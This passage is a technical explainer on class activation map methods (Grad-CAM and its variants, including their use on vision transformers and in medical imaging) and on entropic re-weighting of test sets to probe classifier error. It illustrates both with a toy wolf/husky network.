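Grad-CAM removes the need for a special architecture and retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with averaged derivatives, which backpropagation can compute for any convolutional network:

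a_k = (1/Z) × sum over i of ∂S/∂A_k(i)

Grad-CAM(i) = ReLU(sum over k of a_k × A_k(i))

In a network with global average pooling, raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount raises the map's mean by 1/Z of that amount, so the derivative of the class score is w_k/Z in every cell. The average derivative is also w_k/Z, and Grad-CAM gives the original class activation map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the toy network, the averaged derivatives for "wolf" are 0.5 and 1, and the map is (0.25, 2), half of (0.5, 4). Display software usually rescales each heatmap to its own range, which removes the factor of 1/Z.

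On other networks the formula still produces a map, but the map's mean no longer has to equal the score. This did little harm to localisation in the original tests. With one guess per ImageNet photograph, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG had an error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for the original method on the retrained version. With five guesses, Grad-CAM had the higher error, at 46.4% against 45.1%. Grad-CAM also works on networks that write captions or answer questions, because any differentiable output can replace the class score.

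Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to keep only evidence for the chosen class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class and localised less well. To show evidence against the class, which the ReLU hides, they reversed the sign of the derivatives. This highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map. In a test, 43 crowd workers looked at visualizations of photographs that contained objects of two categories and tried to identify which category each visualization depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is clear, but 61% is a modest score, since guessing between two categories would give 50%.

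### Why one class's map does not explain a choice between two

The toy network's wolf and husky maps both have 0.5 on the animal, so the animal raises both scores equally and supplies no evidence for choosing "wolf" over "husky". A reader who looked only at the wolf map, (0.5, 4), might conclude that the animal supplied a ninth of that evidence. Subtracting the husky map from the wolf map gives (0, 2), so the snow is the only region that separates the classes. The mean of this difference is 1, and subtracting the husky constant of 0.4 leaves 0.6, the gap between the two scores.

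Comparing the two heatmaps by eye would not reveal this if the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, because both maps then become (0, 1) and the wolf and husky pictures are identical.

Rescaling also hides how much evidence there is. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG classified it as an airliner with a probability above 99.99%. The probabilities for the dog and cat classes fell to nearly zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for those classes still marked the animals. The team presented this as Grad-CAM's robustness to the attack, but it also means that a convincing heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network assigns that class a high probability.

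*Finer-CAM* (2025) addresses the problem by changing what the map explains. It argues that class activation maps often miss the small details that separate similar classes, such as two species of bird, because they explain a single class's score, which also rises with the features those classes share. Earlier work had attributed the missed details to the way the maps are computed. *Finer-CAM* explains the target class's score minus a multiple of a similar class's score. In the toy network, a multiple of 0 gives the ordinary wolf map (0.5, 4), a multiple of 0.5 gives (0.25, 3), and a multiple of 1 gives (0, 2).

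The comparison uses only the classifier's weights for the other class, so it needs no picture of that class. In one example, the reference class is the Grandala, a blue mountain bird, and the comparison map highlights a difference in the wings. The method works with several existing ways of computing class activation maps and with models that match images to text.

A comparison map depends on the reference class and the direction of the comparison. In the toy network, "husky rather than wolf" gives (0, −2), which a ReLU turns into a blank map. The blank map is correct because only the constant 0.4 favours "husky", and no region of the image produced it. But a user who expected a heatmap might mistake it for a software fault.

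Using the softmax probability as the target, instead of the logit, makes the map compare the class with its rivals. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is a multiple of the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so on the toy network Grad-CAM gives the difference map multiplied by a constant. With more classes, each rival is weighted in proportion to its probability. The drawback, as with pixel gradients, is saturation. Selvaraju and colleagues used logits, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* uses probabilities for every method it compares, so "Grad-CAM" maps in different papers may explain different quantities.

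### What the variants change

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse class activation maps. Most keep the weighted sum of feature maps but differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed in 2020, addresses a flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging. Suppose the toy network has a fully connected layer in place of the pooling, and its score is twice the activation of A1 in the animal's cell. On the image (0.5, 2), the score is 1. The derivatives are 2 for the animal's cell and 0 for the snow's, so their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average and gets (0.5, 2), which makes the snow four times as hot as the animal even though the snow has no influence on the score. HiResCAM multiplies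 each activation by its own derivative before adding anything up and gets (1, 0), which sums to the score.

This flaw affects only some networks and layers. If the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling, as the last block of a ResNet does, the derivatives of a feature map are the same in every cell, so averaging them loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. The flaw can appear in networks with fully connected layers, including the VGG on which Selvaraju and colleagues ran many of their tests, and in earlier layers of any network.

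There is also an argument for averaging the derivatives, as Grad-CAM does. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats the cells of the grid as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the class score. If the score responds linearly to the activations, HiResCAM's values are the cells' Shapley values. But derivatives can be noisy or close to zero, and Cai considers the activations more dependable because they preserve the layout of the image. By averaging, Grad-CAM retains more of that layout but gives up the exact division of credit among the cells. Because the Shapley result assumes linearity, saturation can still affect HiResCAM.

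LayerCAM sets negative derivatives to zero before multiplying them by the activations. If one feature map adds 3 in a cell and another subtracts 2 because its derivative is negative, the cell's value is 1 in HiResCAM and 3 in LayerCAM. LayerCAM is designed to make the finer grids of earlier layers usable. Grad-CAM++ also focuses on positive derivatives, and uses second and third derivatives to weight the cells within the average. It is designed for photographs that contain several objects of the same class.

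Cai argues that both methods confuse finding objects with explaining a decision, and illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network gives its lowest score for this photograph to an orchid, the yellow lady's slipper. A good map for the orchid should not highlight either animal. Discarding negative evidence makes this error more likely, because a cell can appear to support a class even when the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it.

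Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't use derivatives. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the drop in the score as that map's weight. In the toy network, removing A1 lowers the wolf score by 1.25 and removing A2 lowers it by 1, so the wolf map becomes 1.25 × (0.5, 2) + 1 × (0, 1) = (0.625, 3.5). Compared with the original map, A1 gains weight relative to A2 because A1 is more active on this image, and its activity affects both its weight and the values that the weight multiplies.

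Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask, and weights the feature map by the class score of the masked photograph. The weight depends on the region that the mask leaves visible. In the toy network, A1 and A2 both become the mask (0, 1), which hides the animal and keeps the snow, so they receive equal weights for either class, and the wolf and husky maps are the same. Masks are unlikely to be identical on a grid with hundreds of cells, but feature maps that are active in the same places will receive similar weights even if they respond to different things.

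Both methods need one forward pass per feature map, and a late layer can have a thousand or more. *SVD-Fusion CAM* measured Score-CAM as about eight times slower than the gradient-based variants, while Cai says such methods typically need hundreds of times as much computation.

### A grid of a few hundred cells

VGG's 14 by 14 grid divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Many later networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, with squares of 32 by 32 pixels. To lay the heatmap over the photograph, software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Halfway between the two cells of the toy wolf map, the enlarged map has the value 2.25, although the network computed no value there. This enlargement produces the smooth contours of a typical heatmap, which can make the map look more precise than the grid is.

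*SVD-Fusion CAM* calculates how large an object must be for such a map to locate it. An object that covers 5% of the image covers about 2.5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. After bilinear enlargement, the hottest point always lies at the centre of a cell. An object at least two cells wide and two cells high must contain a cell centre wherever it lies, but a smaller one may fall between centres. The final layer alone is therefore unreliable for objects that cover fewer than about four cells, regardless of how a method chooses its weights.

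The effect is clear in a network trained to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI images, which had 97.9% accuracy and a final grid of 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell. Grad-CAM's hottest point lay inside the tumour in 1.3% of these images, about as often as a randomly chosen point would.

A finer grid helps with localisation. When Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, its grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 and its localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although other changes to the network may have contributed. SVD-Fusion CAM leaves the network unchanged. It keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the derivatives, so a feature map can have different weights in different places, and it merges the final layer's map with one from a finer layer. On the pituitary tumours, adding a 30 by 30 layer raised the hit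 rate from 7.3% to 27.7%.

The benefit of merging layers depends on how the feature maps are weighted and on the size of the object. Merging raised the hit rate over all the tumours by 17.5 points when the weights varied by place, but lowered it by 1.8 points when each feature map had a single weight, as in Grad-CAM. In everyday photographs, merging added 21.4 points for objects that covered less than 5% of the image, but only 1 point for those that covered more than about a third.

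### From chest X-rays to brain scans

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) compares heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, with the regions radiologists mark. The team trained ensembles of 30 convolutional networks to detect ten findings in chest X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs, and support devices. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and the team treated these outlines as the correct answer. A separate group of radiologists did the same task, to measure how well radiologists agree with one another.

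The team measured the overlap between each method's region and the correct outline, as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. It also measured the hit rate in the pointing game, which considers only the hottest point. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet network generally did best of the seven methods but fell short of the second group of radiologists. Its overlap was about a quarter lower on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Its hit rate was significantly lower on seven of the ten findings and significantly higher on none. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation.

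The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. It was widest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 65.9% below the radiologists'. The network classified support devices with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only 35.7% of Grad-CAM's hottest points fell on the device.

The team scored only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, which favoured the heatmaps. The radiologists also had an advantage, because they knew which findings were present before they drew. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the heatmap method or from the network.

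*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a more recent study, reports much better figures. Its Grad-CAM maps on 912 CT images had an average overlap of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had marked. The hit rate was 91%, so the hottest point fell outside the lesion in about 80 images. The study reports only three to five images with lesions that the map missed or highlighted too weakly, typically nodules smaller than 3 millimetres or with little contrast, so this count must include only the worst failures. The tasks differ too much to credit the improvement to Grad-CAM, because the chest X-ray benchmark covered ten kinds of finding and this study covered only lung lesions.

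*SVD-Fusion CAM* makes a more controlled comparison by running every method on the same network and images. The images are 859 brain scans and 1,401 everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. A map's lift is the share of its heat inside the marked region divided by the share of the image that the region covers, so an evenly spread map has a lift of 1.

| Method | Brain scans: lift | Brain scans: hit rate | Photographs: lift | Photographs: hit rate |
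|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 1.40 | 88.2% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

HiResCAM is the best of the older methods on three of the four measures, which supports the objection to averaging. But on overlap in the photographs, Grad-CAM++ comes first with 42.8%, and SVD-Fusion CAM has only 26.1%. The marked boxes cover 44% of these photographs on average, so a broad map overlaps them better than a concentrated one. The comparison also disadvantages LayerCAM, because the team ran it on the final layer although it is designed to use earlier ones.

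Even the best method misses most of the tumours, and grid size does not explain all the misses. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other types of brain tumour, covered a similar number of grid cells (2.5 and 3.0 on average), but Grad-CAM's hottest point lay inside the tumour in 9.4% of the glioma images and 46.9% of the meningioma images. The team suggests that the network may use different evidence for the two. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there, outside the marked region. If so, some of the misses would correctly show what the network used, but the experiment did not test this.

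### Vision transformers have no feature maps of this kind

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens from anywhere in the image. The standard design also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any patch, and computes the class scores from it alone. ViT-B/16, a common model, has 196 patch tokens for a photograph 224 pixels wide, which can be arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. This grid looks like a feature map, but after several layers a token may contain information from distant patches.

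Some transformers average their final patch tokens instead of using a class token. If a linear layer directly follows the average, the derivation of the original class activation map still holds, and the map gives each token's exact share of the class score. However, the evidence in a token may have come from elsewhere in the image. Convolutional networks have a milder form of this problem when each position in the final feature map depends on a large area of the image.

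Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out the choices that anyone adapting Grad-CAM has to make:

- Which layer to explain.
- Which numbers in that layer to treat as feature maps. Candidates include the tokens before attention, the attention weights themselves, the outputs of the attention heads (parallel attention units), and the tokens at the end of the layer.
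- Whether to average the derivatives over the patch tokens or take them from the class token.
- Whether to combine the attention heads before or after the ReLU.
- Which score to differentiate, for example a class score or the match between an image and a caption.

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and Wall and colleagues consider six candidates for the feature maps in each. With two ways of taking the derivatives, that already makes 144 possible maps for one image and one class. They computed examples for a photograph that the model correctly classified as a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer.

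The last layer can produce an almost blank map. The class scores depend only on the final class token, so their derivatives with respect to the final patch tokens are all zero, and the average of those derivatives is zero too. Taking the derivatives with respect to the class token avoids the blank map, but the weights then describe how the class token affects the score, and the method applies them to other tokens.

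Some models that combine images and text use cross-attention, in which each word draws on the image patches, so each word can have its own map. A map for the word "dog" in a caption shows which patches support the match between that word and the image, not why a classifier chose "dog". After cross-attention, the outputs correspond to words and no longer have a spatial layout.

Wall and colleagues then checked how researchers deal with these choices. In April 2026 they searched for papers that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, limited the results to three large open collections, and screened about 550 by hand. Of these, 175 actually applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. The team sorted them by what they cited for the method:

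| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Their own justification, or earlier work whose adaptation they used | 26 |
| Earlier work with a justification, but no statement that they used its method | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| No source | 13 |

The 26 papers with a clear basis contained 13 different adaptations of Grad-CAM to transformers. The most popular adaptation was the basis for eight other papers, while nine of the 13 were not the basis for any. Seventeen papers relied on a library that usually takes the tokens just before a layer's attention step, but its documentation does not justify applying Grad-CAM to transformers.

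The audit counts how papers report their methods, so it does not show that any particular heatmap is wrong. A paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM may have used a sensible adaptation. But readers can't reproduce the map or know what it measures, and authors can choose the most convincing of more than a hundred versions, perhaps without realising it. The harm may be small for the 135 papers that used Grad-CAM only for illustration. Another 23 used the maps as part of a larger system, for instance to produce starting regions for segmentation, and 17 used them for measurement.

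The ambiguity also weakens comparisons between methods. One widely used transformer explanation method was tested against Grad-CAM, which its developers said they had applied in the best way they had found. Outperforming that version of Grad-CAM does not show that the method would outperform the others. Eshghi and colleagues describe alternatives designed for transformers, which follow relevance through the attention layers or use the attention between class and patch tokens. These don't use a formula made for convolutional feature maps, but attention weights alone are not an explanation either, because information also travels through the skip connections around each attention step.

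## Distributional re-weighting: how the model treats different populations

A park service that wants to use the wolf classifier in a snowier region needs to know how often the classifier will make mistakes there. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2023) estimate this error rate by re-weighting the cases already in the test set. Their paper, *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection*, is the final version of the one that introduced the method.

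Distributional re-weighting requires only a table with one row per test case, containing the inputs, the model's prediction and the true label. Once the predictions exist, the method doesn't use gradients, feature maps or the model itself, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network.

### The argument for using only real cases

Many explanation methods run the model on artificial inputs. Bachoc and colleagues object that these inputs may be outliers, especially when a method changes one variable and leaves the others alone. Giving an 18-year-old a doctorate, for instance, produces a combination that almost never occurs, so the model's output for it is weak evidence of how the model treats real people. The same objection applies to integrated gradients, because most of the images between the black baseline and the photograph are unlike anything in the test set. Re-weighting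 avoids the problem because every row of the table remains a real case.

They also object to ordinary importance scores, which give each variable a single number for the whole dataset. That number usually doesn't show whether a higher value of the variable raises or lowers the output. A re-weighting curve shows the direction, and it can rise steeply on one side of the current average and stay flat on the other.

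### Floods and financial crises

The method comes from the sensitivity analysis of computer codes, which studies how uncertain inputs affect a simulation's output. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, including Gamboa, considered a simulation of a river that may overflow a dyke. Engineers describe inputs such as the flow rate by probability distributions, but those distributions are estimates. So the team asked how the probability of a flood would change if the mean of an input were higher or lower.

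*Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) explains that many distributions can have the same mean. Both papers choose the distribution with the required mean that is closest to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Lemaître and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, of which about 86 ended in a flood. For each new mean, they re-weighted these simulations by the ratio of the new probability density to the old instead of running new ones. A higher average flow rate greatly increased the flood risk, and a higher riverbed friction coefficient greatly reduced it. The confidence intervals for the upstream and downstream riverbed heights overlapped, so the team could not tell which of the two mattered more.

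These engineers assumed that the inputs were independent, and *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) notes that the original distribution's mean or variance can be shifted only if it is well defined. Re-weighting a test set requires neither assumption, because the test set's mean and variance always exist and each weight applies to a whole case, which keeps a person's age and education together.

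Bank supervisors ask similar questions about economic shocks. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, explains that a useful stress test must be severe and plausible. Mild shocks may leave the system within its normal range, while a hand-picked combination of extremes may be too unlikely to guide a decision. According to Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Breuer and Csiszár proposed a systematic stress test in 2013 that finds the distribution that maximises a portfolio's loss, with a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep it plausible.

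In the method of Bachoc and colleagues, the analyst chooses a statistic, such as the average age, and a new value for it, rather than searching for the worst case. The mathematics comes from theorems that Csiszár published in 1975 and 1984 about the closest distribution that satisfies a set of constraints. In their 2022 slides, *Gems.ai la librairie pour l’explicabilité des modèles de Machine Learning*, Loubes and Risser describe the method as a stress test that goes "from banking system to medical system". ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence, lists the GEMS.AI software among its open-source packages.

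### Deriving the weights

Let x_i be the value of the chosen variable in case i, p_i the new weight of that case, and t the mean that the analyst wants. The divergence from the original equal weights is

KL = sum over i of p_i × log(n p_i)

It is zero when every weight is 1/n and grows as the weights become more unequal. The task is to make it as small as possible while the weights add up to one and the weighted mean, the sum of p_i x_i, equals t.

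The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the two conditions. It gives each a constant, here c and ξ, and sets the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

log(n p_i) + 1 = c + ξ x_i

The logarithm of each weight is therefore a linear function of x_i, so the weight itself is an exponential. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one:

p_i = exp(ξ x_i) / sum over j of exp(ξ x_j)

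This is the softmax formula again, with test cases in place of classes. A positive ξ gives more weight to cases with larger values, and a negative ξ gives them less.

It remains to find the ξ that produces the right mean. Bachoc and colleagues find it by minimising

H(ξ) = log((1/n) × sum over i of exp(ξ x_i)) − ξ t

The derivative of H is the weighted mean minus t, so it is zero when the weighted mean equals t. The second derivative is the weighted variance of x, which is positive unless all cases have the same value. H is therefore strictly convex and has at most one minimum. That minimum exists whenever t lies strictly between the smallest and largest values in the test set, and gradient descent will find it.

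Each step of the search needs one pass through the data and no new predictions. On an ordinary laptop, computing 21 levels of stress for each of 10 variables took 0.76 seconds with 10,000 cases and 86 seconds with a million. With 10,000 cases and 1,000 variables, it took 82.5 seconds.

### Four images with more and more snow

We give the two-pixel network four images. The left pixel, on the animal, is 0.5 in all of them, and the right pixel, on the background, is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The wolf score minus the husky score is −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, so the network classifies the last two images as "wolf". Only the last one actually shows a wolf. Under equal weights, the mean of the right pixel is 1.5, half the predictions are "wolf", and the error rate is 25%.

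Now we raise the mean to 2. The four weights are proportional to 1, q, q² and q³, where q = exp(ξ), and the condition on the mean simplifies to q³ = q + 2. The solution is q ≈ 1.52, or ξ ≈ 0.42. The table gives the result for this and other means. Its last column is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision.

| Mean of right pixel | Weights of the four images | Predicted "wolf" | Error rate | Effective sample size |
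|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.12 | 30% | 18% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.28, 0.42 | 70% | 28% | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.65 | 88% | 24% | 2.1 |
| 2.9 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.08, 0.91 | 99% | 8% | 1.2 |

The share of "wolf" predictions keeps rising as the mean brightness increases, but the error rate peaks at a mean of 2 and then falls. The network misclassifies only the third image, whose weight is greatest when the mean equals that image's brightness. As the mean rises further, weight shifts to the fourth image, which the network classifies correctly. An engineer who computed only the change from 1.5 to 2 would wrongly expect the error rate to keep rising as the amount of snow increases.

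Many other sets of weights give a mean of 2, and their error rates range from zero (a third of the weight on the first image and two thirds on the last) to 100% (all the weight on the third image). Entropic projection chooses the weights that change the original distribution least. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict what a real snowy region would look like.

### Stressing the spread instead of the mean

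The same derivation works for any statistic that is an average. To change a variable's variance without changing its mean, the analyst fixes the averages of x and x², and the weights become proportional to exp(ξ₁x + ξ₂x²). In the toy example, the right pixel has a variance of 1.25. Raising it to 1.65 gives weights of 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. The network still predicts "wolf" half the time, but the error rate falls from 25% to 15% because images of intermediate brightness now have less weight. A curve that varied only the mean would not show this effect.

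To control the covariance of two variables, the analyst fixes their means and the average of their product. Setting the covariance to zero is one way to examine correlated variables separately. The analyst can also change several means at once.

### A common scale from −1 to 1

Adding five years to the average age is a large change, while adding five dollars to the average capital gain is a tiny one. To put variables on the same scale, Bachoc and colleagues measure each stress by a number τ between −1 and 1. At τ = 0, the mean does not change. At τ = 1, it moves to the 95% quantile, the value that about 95% of the test cases do not exceed, and at τ = −1, it moves to the 5% quantile. Between these points, it moves in proportion to τ.

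With only four images, their rule puts the 95% quantile of the right pixel at its maximum, 3. A mean of 2 is a third of the way from 1.5 to 3, so τ is 1/3. However, τ cannot reach 1, because the new mean must be strictly below the maximum. Either end of the scale can also be unreachable in a large test set, if more than 5% of the cases share the lowest or highest value. For example, if a pixel is black in more than 5% of the images, its 5% quantile is black. The weights can then only approach the limit in which the images where that pixel is black share all the weight equally and the others have none.

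For each value of τ, the analyst can compute the share of predictions in each class, the error rate, and the true and false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual wolves that the network labels "wolf", and the false positive rate is usually the share of other animals that it labels "wolf". But the formula that Bachoc and colleagues print for the false positive rate divides by everything labelled "wolf", which gives what is usually called the false discovery rate. Readers need to know which definition a curve uses, because the two rates can move in opposite directions. When the mean of the right pixel increases from 1.5 to 2, the usual false positive rate rises from 33% to 48%, while the rate from the printed formula falls from 50% to 40%.

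If the model predicts a number, the analyst can plot the average and variance of its predictions, and its typical error. Bachoc and colleagues did this for a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston from 506 records. Raising τ for the average number of rooms from −0.5 to 0 increased the average predicted price by $3,000, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 added another $6,800, a difference that a single importance score would not show.

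### Who earns more than $50,000

The main demonstration uses the Adult Income dataset, about 32,000 records of adults with 14 attributes each. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Bachoc and colleagues trained three models on 25,600 records: a logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They kept the other 6,400 for testing. They drew curves for five numerical variables, using 21 values of τ for each.

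Education stood out in all three models, which predicted more high incomes as average education rose. High capital gains and, less obviously, high capital losses were also associated with predictions of high income. Raising the average age from 38.6, its value in the data, to 45 increased the share of predicted high incomes. Age had its clearest effect at the younger end.

The error curves, unlike the prediction curves, showed that errors rose with average education and even more with average working hours. The team's explanation is that people with high incomes usually work long hours, but many people who work long hours don't have high incomes. An organisation planning to use one of these models on a group with unusually long hours would have good reason to check its accuracy on that group first.

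The team also varied average education and average working hours together for XGBoost. They report that the most educated people are slightly less likely to be predicted a high income if they work more than 52 hours a week. But the plot shows populations in which average education is high and average hours exceed 52. Such populations still contain people with little education and short hours, so the plot doesn't establish the claim about individuals. The single-variable curve for education can't isolate the effect of education either, because a population with more education also differs in whatever goes with education in the data.

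In another test, the team generated a million artificial cases with five independent variables, using a logistic formula with known coefficients of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The curves recovered the signs and order of the coefficients. However, the team plotted the generated labels rather than a trained model's predictions, so the test confirms only that re-weighting can recover relationships in data.

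### Handwritten digits in nine seconds

For images, Bachoc and colleagues treated each pixel as a variable. They trained a convolutional network on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on another 10,000, where its accuracy was above 99%. They then re-weighted the test set towards images where a given pixel was bright, and towards images where it was dark, and recorded how often the network predicted each digit. A value of 0.15 on the resulting map for "7" means the share of predicted sevens is 0.15 higher when the pixel tends to be bright.

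Repeating this for all 784 pixels and all ten digits took about 9 seconds on a laptop. The team also averaged LIME and SHAP maps over all the test images of a seven, which took about 7 hours for LIME and about 10 hours for SHAP. The methods did different work, however, because LIME and SHAP called the network repeatedly to explain each image, whereas re-weighting summarised existing predictions.

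The maps look sensible, though they mostly show where people put ink when they write each digit. According to the team, the network recognises a 6 by its lower part and a 5 more by its top stroke, and the most distinctive part of a 9 is where the ring meets the stem. But a network that is right more than 99% of the time predicts "7" almost exactly when the image shows a seven, so replacing its predictions with the true labels would give nearly the same maps. So would using any other network with similar accuracy, even one that recognises digits in a quite different way.

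Plotting the true labels next to the predictions helps show how much of a change in the predictions reflects a change in the data. In the toy example, raising the mean of the right pixel to 2 increases the predicted share of wolves from 50% to 70%, while the true share rises from 25% to 42%. Part of the rise in "wolf" predictions is therefore correct, because wolves are more common among the snowy images.

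The digit maps show no effect at the edges, but this doesn't support the team's conclusion that those pixels have no impact on the predictions. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the outermost pixels are black in nearly every image, and re-weighting can't brighten a pixel that never varies. Likewise, the left pixel in the toy example is 0.5 in all four images, so re-weighting can't show how the network responds to it, although its gradient for the wolf score is 0.5.

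### Why photographs need recorded variables

Single pixels work fairly well for MNIST because the digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel tends to cover the same part of each digit. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may cover fur in one picture, snow in another and sky in a third. Weighting a test set towards pictures that are bright at that pixel favours white animals, snowfields and overexposed shots alike, so the resulting curve has no clear meaning. These pictures will usually be bright at neighbouring pixels too, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen pixel either.

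The team's experiment with faces falls between these cases. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities in varied poses and against varied backgrounds, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "attractive". Bachoc and colleagues trained a network to predict "attractive", then computed separate pixel maps for photographs labelled female and male, which took about three minutes. They concluded that the network relies more on hair for men and more on the outline of the face for women. They used the whole collection, including the training images, for which the predictions matched the labels more than 90% of the time. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the people who chose the labels, as with the digits.

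The comparison of men and women was possible only because someone had recorded each person's sex. Studying snow in the same way takes a similar record, though a yes or no for each photograph is enough. Some variables are easy to compute. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes use the average brightness of the whole image and state that they are not interested in the importance of single pixels, although their method alters the images instead of re-weighting them. Snow, camera type or a patient's ethnicity usually has to come from human annotation or existing records. Re-weighting can't stress a variable that nobody has recorded, and looking for unnamed groups takes other methods.

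With a yes-or-no variable, the calculation is simple. All snowy pictures have the same x_i, so they share one weight, and all the other pictures share another. Suppose 20 of 100 test photographs contain snow, and the network gets 30% of the snowy ones and 5% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If half the pictures were snowy, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The curve is a straight line between the two groups' error rates, so a table of those two rates would give the same information. Entropic projection is more useful when the variable has many values or when the analyst wants to control several variables at once.

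### How many cases are left

Unequal weights make an average less reliable, because it depends more on a few cases. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum over i of p_i²)

The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it equals n, the number of images. With weights of 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42, the squares add up to about 0.30, so the four images count as about 3.3. If the weights are changed to raise the mean to 2.9, the images count as only 1.2, and the error rate depends almost entirely on whether the network classifies the last image correctly.

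For a bell-shaped variable, re-weighting the test set to shift the mean by d standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to a fraction of about exp(−d²) of the original. A shift of one standard deviation leaves 37%. The ends of the τ scale lie about 1.64 standard deviations from the mean and leave less than 7%, so a test set of 6,400 people would count as about 430. That may be enough to estimate an overall error rate, but not the error rate of a small group within it. A shift of three standard deviations would reduce the effective sample size to about one. Estimates in the middle of a curve are therefore much more reliable than those at its ends, and a plot that gives the effective sample size or a confidence interval at each point shows this.

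Such a stress also changes the population more than "the closest distribution" suggests. At τ = 1, the new population's mean is a value that only one in twenty of the original cases exceeded. The new population is the closest to the original among those with that mean, but the model may never be used on a population like it.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that the re-weighted test set approaches the re-weighted true population as the test set grows. Their bound on the distance between the two shrinks very slowly, in proportion to n raised to the power −1/(p + 2), where n is the number of test cases and p is the number of variables. For the 14 variables of the income data, halving the bound takes about 65,000 times as many cases. This bound covers the whole joint distribution, but a single average such as an error rate converges at the ordinary rate of 1/√n, so four times as many cases roughly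 halve its uncertainty. They also prove that ξ converges at this faster rate.

### Out of reach

Re-weighting can't move an input's mean outside the range of values in the test set. The brightest background in the toy example is 3, so the method can't show how the network behaves at 5. Lemaître and colleagues noted that their shifts left the range of each input unchanged, and showed that as the mean of a uniform distribution rises, the probability concentrates near the upper limit. Similarly, re-weighting a test set without night photographs can't give an error rate for night photographs.

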